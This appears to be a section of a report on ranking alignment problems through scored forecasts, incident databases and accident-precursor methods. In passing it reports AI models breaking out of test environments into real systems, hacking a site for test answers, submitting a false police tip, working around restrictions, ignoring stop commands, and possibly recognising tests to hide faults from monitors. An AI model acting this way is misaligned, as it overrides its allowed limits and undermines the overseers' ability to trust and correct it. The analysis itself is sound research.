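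Research can also affect the importance figure, because forecasters usually assume that some work will continue. When Carlsmith gave the third step only 40%, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Suppose one failure mode would have a 0.08 probability of causing disaster if all research on it stopped, but an analyst expects its many researchers to reduce that to 0.02. Another failure mode has no researchers and a probability of 0.04. The second ranks higher if the analyst compares expected outcomes, but the first ranks higher if the analyst assumes no further research.

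Medicine has the same difficulty with diseases that are rare only because vaccination continues. Their burden can be estimated with or without continued vaccination, and both estimates are valid. But if an analyst assumes more future research on one alignment problem than on another, that difference alone can make a problem look neglected or overfunded. Every probability in a comparison should therefore be based on the same assumption about future work.

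## Using forecasts whose accuracy can be scored

Most probabilities in a threat model concern events that may be decades away, so the people who estimate them seldom learn how wrong they were. Anyone can check a forecast about the next few years once its deadline passes, so forecasters can correct their errors in a way that expert raters cannot. But the harms that would make an alignment problem important are mostly further ahead than any period over which forecasters' accuracy has been measured.

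### How scoring works

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In a 2022 tournament, experts gave a 21.4% probability to the result that language models later achieved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters gave it 9.3%. If the result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the forecasts receive the following scores.

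| Group | Forecast | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 21.4% | (1 − 0.214)² = 0.618 | 0.214² = 0.046 |
| Superforecasters | 9.3% | (1 − 0.093)² = 0.823 | 0.093² = 0.009 |

Both groups did worse than someone who said 50% would have. But one question is weak evidence about skill. Events that an excellent forecaster rates at 9.3% should still happen about one time in eleven, and the forecaster will score 0.823 each time one does.

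The average score over many questions depends on calibration and resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) defines in its instructions to a language model. Calibration means that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and their average score is 0.09.

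Scoring also puts a price on exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the reported probability, and it is zero when the report is honest. Suppose a researcher privately thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem they study will cause a serious accident by 2030, but says 40% to attract funding. The honest answer has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the exaggeration adds (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, which doubles the expected score. An opinion survey doesn't penalize this exaggeration. The penalty only works if the researcher cares about the score at least as much as about the funding.

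Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. For example, Metaculus (2023), a public forecasting site, asked whether a major cyberattack that relied on a language model would happen before 2025. Its users gave this a 0.4% chance and it did not happen, so their score was 0.000016, which is nearly perfect. But almost anyone would have done well on that question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a worse score, a median of 0.111, for superforecasters on two rounds of ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions.

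### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test of whether scored forecasts can inform judgements about distant risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some with deadlines a few years away and others running to 2100.

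The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was much wider for AI. That gap barely narrowed when they worked together and were rewarded for persuasive arguments.

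Scoring will never show anyone which extinction forecast was better, because extinction would leave nobody to score them and survival would barely separate their scores. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% would score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% would score 0.000014. Forecasters can show that they are good at estimating small probabilities only by answering many questions, and extinction is a single event. If 100 independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen is about 5%, so if none did, that would be evidence against the 3% figure.

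By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

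| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. That makes them weak evidence that the experts understood AI better or that their higher estimates of its dangers deserve more trust. The experts were also more optimistic about green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected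 direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general expectation of fast technological progress would explain the experts' results in both fields.

Two simple algorithms did at least as well as the individual forecasters. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. They benefited from the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither would be much use for judging alignment problems, because an algorithm that assumes no change will always predict that an unprecedented failure won't happen. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but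 it did not beat trend extrapolation.

#### Near accuracy and distant risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It found no agreement among the most accurate forecasters that would have been a reason to prefer their estimates.

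Skill may still matter for distant forecasts. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, which pulls a correlation toward zero. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could have missed a modest relationship, though it is less likely to have missed a strong one.

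*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), written before these results, preferred the superforecasters' estimates. It cites signs of a bias toward pessimism among people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe, and what it calls scant evidence from other forecasting studies. In one of those studies, superforecasters were better than academics at predicting the range in which the effects of development programmes would fall after two to nine years. The paper also notes that people with lower estimates of catastrophe were better at predicting other people's forecasts, but this shows only that they knew what others thought. The first two arguments are weaker now that the 2025 check has found that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that experts made better forecasts on AI.

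Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the subject combines "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". More feedback is due in 2030, when another set of the tournament's questions resolves. Accuracy over eight years can then be compared with accuracy over three, though both periods end long before 2100.

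### The search for shared test questions

Another approach is to ask people who disagree which near-term events would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the domain experts in this concerned group.

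The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and talking in pairs, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited governments' and the public's response to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well, because each side could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

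Rosenberg and colleagues called a question a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Together with the participants, they came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test.

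| | Sceptic's risk estimate | Concerned participant's risk estimate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic put the chance of a yes at 15% and the concerned participant put it at 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Using a logarithmic measure, the researchers put the reduction at about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 points. A yes would widen the gap between these two participants, and nearly all of the expected reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the answer is no.

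Most of the disagreement therefore concerns events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. An estimate of importance can thus depend more on its cut-off date than on which group made it.

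### LEAP's forecasts of major harm

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions are settled soon enough to show who forecasts well. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

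One question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, but in 2022 they had been much less pessimistic than experts about extinction, so a lower threshold of harm can reverse which group looks more worried.

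Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives a rough probability of 16%. The Delphi panel put catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, though it also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. In October 2025, Metaculus listed a 40% forecast that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or do $200 billion of damage before 2032. That event is narrower than LEAP's and has a higher threshold, so it should be less likely, yet its forecast probability is more than twice as high. The two sets of forecasters can't both be right, and by 2032 there will be some evidence about which is closer.

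LEAP also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's forecasts for catastrophes caused by AI.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
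| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts also attributed about 30% of such catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. These conditional forecasts are useful because a ranking of alignment problems may depend on the speed of progress. Suppose problem A has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid, while problem B has 1% and 2%. If r is the probability of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, A's total is 0.5 + 3.5r percent and B's is 1 + r percent. A is more important whenever r exceeds 20%, so two people who agree on all four probabilities could still rank the problems differently if they disagree about r.

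A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If progress is rapid, nobody will learn whether 2% was right for the slow scenario. The comparison also doesn't show that speed alone causes the extra risk, because a world with rapid progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

The answer to even a simple question can depend on a technicality. In the same wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because the models had already been released, though a reader who wanted to know whether governments would restrict advanced AI might have counted it.

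### Questions that a panel's opinion resolves

Scoring corrects forecasts only if the outcome doesn't depend on what forecasters believe. Some questions don't meet this condition. For example, LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each, in 2030, as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute first reported these answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, then corrected the wording of LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, after readers objected.

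Expecting 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" is different from believing there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. Someone else could think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, which also gives an average expected share of 23%.

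Forecasting which problem a panel of researchers will call most serious would make the measure of importance circular again. Suppose 60 of the 100 alignment researchers on a panel study deception during tests and will always call it the most serious problem. A forecaster who knows the panel's membership can predict that 60% will choose it in 2030 and get a perfect score, even if deception during tests has harmed nobody by then.

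Rosenberg and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of AI extinction to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Another question was whether a theoretical solution to alignment would exist by 2030, and experts chosen by the concerned team would decide the answer.

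Such questions still have some value. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, people whose reasoning you trust may have changed their minds because of surprising new information. The questions also let a survey reward careful answers about matters that nobody can observe for decades. But if the aim is to check a field's priorities, someone outside the field has to decide the outcome. LEAP's question about democracies becoming authoritarian relies on an index from the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index also involves judgement, but the forecasters don't produce it.

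### Forecasts for particular failure modes

The forecasts above concern total harm and seldom separate one alignment problem from another, which is their main gap. LEAP comes a little closer by asking what might cause a major harm event. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, but neither is an alignment problem. A system that shuts down a power grid could have misread a sensor, pursued a flawed objective or obeyed an attacker. The Metaculus question about malfunctions excludes some misuse but still combines failures like the misread sensor with flawed objectives.

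Judging which alignment problems are neglected requires an estimate of each problem's share of the harm. People can agree about the shares while disagreeing about the total. A sceptic who puts the total risk at 0.12% and a concerned researcher who puts it at 20% could both attribute half of it to deception during tests. A tournament could easily ask participants to divide their totals between failure modes, although nobody could score the answers directly.

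Some questions about single failure modes can be scored. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it displayed power-seeking behaviour. The median forecast was 30% in the concerned group and 5% among the sceptics. The answer could be yes because power-seeking had become dangerous, or only because a cautious company had switched off a system after a minor incident. They also asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI systems pursuing goals such as self-preservation as a means to other ends. The medians were 65% and 14%, but learning the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate of existential catastrophe much, if at all. One participant complained that the forecast depended almost entirely on who judged the demonstrations.

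More useful questions would name the failure, the harm and an outside judge. For a system that behaves well only when it detects a test, one could ask:

> Before January 1, 2030, will a court, regulator or official accident investigator find that an AI system caused at least one death or $10 million of losses, and that it had passed its safety tests because it recognised them as tests?

A yes would show that this failure had caused harm outside the laboratory. A no would be much harder to interpret, because a system that hides its behaviour from testers might also hide it from investigators. The right forecast is 2% if such an accident has a 10% chance of happening and investigators would have a 20% chance of identifying the cause, but it is also 2% if those chances are 2.5% and 80%. More research on test detection would probably make investigators better at recognising it, so the forecast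 could rise without any increase in harm. Forecasters should therefore give a separate probability that investigators would identify the cause.

The detection problem is smaller for a question about a test that someone will definitely run. For systems that learn to satisfy a flawed reward signal, an institute that does not build AI models could prepare 500 programming tasks, plant a flaw in each automatic grader, keep the tasks secret and ask:

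> In March 2029, on what percentage of these tasks will the highest-scoring publicly available AI model exploit the flaw in the grader instead of doing the work?

This produces an answer even if no accident happens, and the institute could repeat it every year with new tasks. Forecasters who expect the problem to fade would have to commit to a lower number. The answer would help with the first step of a threat model, which is establishing whether a leading system has the fault. It would not show how often real graders have such flaws, whether anyone would put the system in charge of critical work, or how many people would be hurt. A model that exploits 1% of the planted flaws could cause a disaster, while one that exploits 30% does little damage because engineers check its work.

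A third question could ask about shares directly:

> What percentage of serious AI accidents in 2029 will official investigators attribute mainly to a flawed objective, to behaviour that differed from tests, to malicious instructions, and to other causes? An accident counts if official investigators link it to an AI system and it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of losses.

Forecasters' percentages would have to add up to 100, so a specialist who inflated the percentage for one failure mode would have to lower another. Total deaths constrain estimates of disease burden in a similar way. The question would be void if there were no qualifying accidents, and with only three or four, chance would largely determine the shares. The question also counts an accident that kills ten people the same as one that kills ten thousand. An analyst could ask for shares of deaths instead, but a single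 disaster might then decide the result. Neither version would help much in judging a failure mode whose expected harm comes mainly from a catastrophe after 2029.

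## Using observed failures and incidents

Some AI failures have already happened, so researchers don't have to forecast them. Records of these failures are the closest thing alignment research has to data on disease burden. A system can do harm whether or not anyone studies the cause, and a record of that harm can contradict what researchers expected. But most of these records begin with a journalist or with a company that decided to look for failures, whereas hospitals and death registers collect health data routinely.

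### From a list of incidents to a rate

To compare problems using a list of incidents, an analyst needs a definition of what counts, a severity scale, a count of how often people used the systems, and a known chance of detection. The chance of detection is the share of failures that somebody notices and reports. Two divisions then turn the list into a rate:

estimated incidents = listed incidents / chance of detection

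rate = estimated incidents / number of uses

Suppose a database lists 30 cases of one failure, which people detect half the time, and 3 cases of another, which they detect 2% of the time. Dividing by the detection rates gives estimates of 60 and 150 actual cases, so the second failure is more common even though the database lists fewer cases of it. But if each case of the first failure does $1 million of damage and each case of the second does $100,000, the first does more damage in total, $60 million compared with $15 million.

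Disease burden measures total harm, so comparing two problems today requires only the estimated number of incidents and the average harm for each. Comparing years or systems also requires the number of uses. If incidents double while use triples, each use has become safer on average, even though total harm has grown.

Two figures from 2026 show how much an incident rate depends on which runs are counted. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had earlier searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found six in which models had broken into real organizations' systems, according to figures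 quoted by Willison (2026) in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. That rate is 0.004%, almost 5,000 times lower.

The models, definitions and opportunity to cause harm all differed. Anthropic counted every run in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. If only 1% of those runs really had a connection, the rate among them would be about 0.4%. The institute's figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 43 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%.

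### What the public databases count

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, which indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Most entries come from news reports that volunteers and editors submit.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence for 25, errors in legal and other formal records for 19, and robots and vehicles for 18. Eleven fall under agentic systems and cybersecurity, the theme closest to alignment research. In one, an AI agent reportedly kept trying to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. Another is a ransomware operation driven by a language model, which may have done what its operators wanted. An analyst would have to read all eleven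 to find the alignment failures.

Atherton warns against treating the groups as measures of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what the database's editors were researching. After seeing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Other countries may have had as many incidents that no one collected.

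The database added 37% more incidents in those three months than the 108 Atherton described for November to January. Some of the increase may be real, but the later batch includes incidents dated as far back as 2020. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that counts for past years keep changing, so the newest year will usually look too low at first.

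Each incident gets one entry, whatever its severity. The May to July batch has one entry for a system that reportedly skipped graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony and one for a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger list by processing news articles automatically. In early December 2026 its monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. That is about 25 new entries a day, compared with fewer than two a day in the AI Incident Database's summer batch. The difference comes largely from the OECD's broader definition, which covers hazards as well as harms. Its entries include a Chinese minister's warning about AI and a Dutch company's lawsuit over training data.

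The OECD also notes that coverage of incidents has fallen as a share of all AI news. More articles about AI stock prices would be enough to lower that share, so the decline isn't evidence that AI has become safer.

Counting alignment failures also requires deciding what caused each incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the break-ins during Anthropic's tests to badly configured test environments. Anthropic also blames the configuration, but calls the models' actions misaligned. One analyst could therefore file the incidents under security engineering and another under alignment. Language models now do much of this sorting. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers on reports from the AI Incident Database.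 Better sorting would make the categories more consistent, but the counts would still omit incidents that no newspaper covered.

### Anthropic's disclosures

AI developers can see failures that never reach the news, and they know how often people use their systems. hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, list rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring. The monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In a billion responses, that would be fewer than 100,000 cases of getting around restrictions and fewer than 2,000 of clear dishonesty. These rates cover only detected behaviour, so the true rates depend on how much the monitors miss.

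Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 show that failures can go unnoticed even in a developer's own logs. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. Willison reports that this led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found the three incidents in six runs.

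Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. While preparing material for METR in August, staff noticed that the first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, filtering them for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

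Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9. It describes models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and thought their real-world impact was minimal. It attributed most of them to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

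In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to the public, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

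A spam filter caught the notification email, and no detective saw the tip. Anthropic found it on September 28, after 72 days. The police say they learned of it on October 7, while Anthropic says October 8. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed security tests first and scenarios it considered lower-risk, including this one, last. It also describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, while the false tip was still undiscovered.

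Anthropic looked first where it expected trouble, which is sensible for preventing harm. But an early count would have included break-ins and no false tips, and a reader could have thought this difference reflected how the models behaved. This is detection bias, a difference between recorded and actual failures caused by where people look. It makes incident data partly circular, because researchers search most thoroughly for the problems that already worry them.

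Research can also cause incidents. All of the break-ins happened during security tests. In the autumn, agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI during an alignment evaluation, and the AI Incident Database listed this as a separate incident. If testers double their work on hacking and do none on another failure mode, hacking incidents will probably rise even if the models stay the same.

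Companies also choose when to disclose. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months after they happened. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds can therefore appear to have worse models than one that does neither.

### Estimating the incidents nobody listed

The overlap between two lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many marked animals are in a second catch.

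Suppose one source lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The second source found 12 of the first source's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 40 entries are a fifth of the total:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. With only 12 matches, the estimate is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95% range of about 120 to 265.

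The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident no more likely to appear on the other. If the sources cover the same kinds of events, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. In the following invented example, the two lists have almost the same numbers as before, but the true number of incidents is 1,000.

| | Newsworthy | Obscure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
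| Incidents that happened | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On the first list | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On the second list | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Expected on both | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 |

Nearly all the matches are newsworthy incidents, so the formula gives about 197 and misses four-fifths of the total. Estimating the groups separately works for the newsworthy incidents (50 × 24 / 12 = 100), but the obscure ones will probably have no matches, in which case the formula would divide by zero. The estimate can also be too high, for example when one source covers only English reports and the other only Japanese ones, because they'll share few incidents.

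The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair for estimating the total number of incidents from their overlap, since both rely on the news. Insurance claims or developers' logs would make a better second source. Even then, someone has to decide whether two vague reports describe the same event, and each missed match raises the estimate.

For example, the first of Anthropic's two main searches found three break-ins and the second found four, including the same three. The formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missing. But Claude reviewed the transcripts in the second search, and the people who designed that search already knew about all four. The result is good evidence that few obvious break-ins remain in those logs, but much weaker evidence about failures that Claude would not recognise, which would be missing from both searches.

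### Did earlier predictions come true?

If researchers correctly predicted today's failures, that would be a reason to trust them about problems that have not caused incidents yet. A fair check needs a list of possible failures written before they occurred. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways machine learning systems might cause accidents.

| Problem | Meaning | Later case | Match |
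| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Harm to things the goal does not mention | False tip to the Philadelphia police | Clear |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the intended task | OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face for test answers | Clear |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot check in full | False tip unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days | Clear, though the failure lies in the supervision |
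| Safe exploration | Trying new actions without doing damage while learning | Agents submitting real forms on live websites | Partial, since these were tests and not training |
| Distributional shift | Failing in conditions unlike the training data | Waymo robotaxi that reportedly drove onto a flooded Texas road | Plausible, but the cause is uncertain |

Developers now routinely test for some of these problems. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests for reward hacking among the pre-release checks.

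This is a respectable record for a paper written before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, but the test was fairly easy. The categories are broad, and the paper set no deadlines or probabilities. Reward hacking had also already been observed. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to design a circuit that kept time, produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

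The list also lacks some failures that are now common. The 19 incidents involving formal records in Atherton's batch include several court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Another 11 involve chatbots and interpersonal harm, including alleged encouragement of delusions and suicide. Attacks that hide instructions in a document to take over a language model that reads it are also hard to find in the 2016 paper. It would be hard to show that nobody foresaw these failures. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even a simple chatbot could induce delusional thinking in ordinary people, but the 2016 list does not include that warning.

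A generous judge could still fit some of these failures into the categories. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions may have learned to do so because people rewarded agreeable answers, which would count as reward hacking. But matches are easier to find when the categories are broad, so each match means less.

Counting only the hits exaggerates foresight. Suppose a list names five failure modes and four of them appear. That 80% accuracy is no better than picking at random if 16 of the 20 failure modes that people worried about at the time appeared. If ten important kinds of failure appeared in total, the list also missed six. A proper review would choose its lists without looking at which ones turned out well, and it would include predictions that failed and failures that no one predicted. Someone who didn't write the lists would judge whether each prediction matched what happened.

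*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, did not estimate how much harm each problem would cause. Even if every kind of failure it named were later observed, that would be limited evidence about the problems' importance and could not support a ranking of them.

### Failures that leave no early incidents

The most serious objection to incident data is that the worst failures may not appear in it until it is too late. Some may become possible only when AI systems are much more capable or control much more, with no milder version beforehand. Medicine's benchmark has a similar gap, since COVID-19 accounted for no DALYs in 2018. Other failures may already exist but stay hidden because the system behaves well whenever people are likely to be watching. A ranking based on incidents would then give the least weight to deception, even though deception could hide more incidents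 than any other problem.

Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. It found that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four break-ins. But among the limitations in its August risk report, Anthropic says that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

How reassuring an empty record is depends on the chance of detection. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden fault, and monitors find nothing. If they had a 90% chance of noticing such a fault, the probability falls to about 1%. If they had a 20% chance, it falls only to about 8%:

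0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082

#### Accident precursors

Nuclear safety regulators also have to judge the risk of disasters that almost never happen. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which studies events that could have damaged a reactor's core but did not. The law requires plant operators to report certain faults. Analysts enter each one into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

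In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The lining held, so a list of accidents would omit the incident. Analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the corrosion had increased the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

The same plant also had an early version of the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and they realised the mistake in time. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. A milder incident had therefore preceded an accident of unprecedented severity, but the people who could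 have acted on it didn't do so in time.

The method could also give near misses in AI a severity score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false police tip had a 30% chance of passing the spam filter, a reviewer who saw it had a 10% chance of forwarding it, and a forwarded tip had a 5% chance of contributing to a wrongful arrest. The product is 0.0015, so a thousand similar tips would contribute to 1.5 wrongful arrests on average, even if the first few hundred harmed nobody. Anthropic's figures already include possible precursors. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models made use of several configuration errors in the company's test environments without compromising anything outside them.

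This answers the objection well for failures that develop through visible partial failures, such as agents that work around restrictions, but less well for failures that need a level of capability no system has reached. Engineers know from decades of operation how often pumps and valves fail, and the number of reactors and their hours of use are recorded. Nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards around an AI system, and a precursor analysis gives no information about a path to disaster that its model leaves out.

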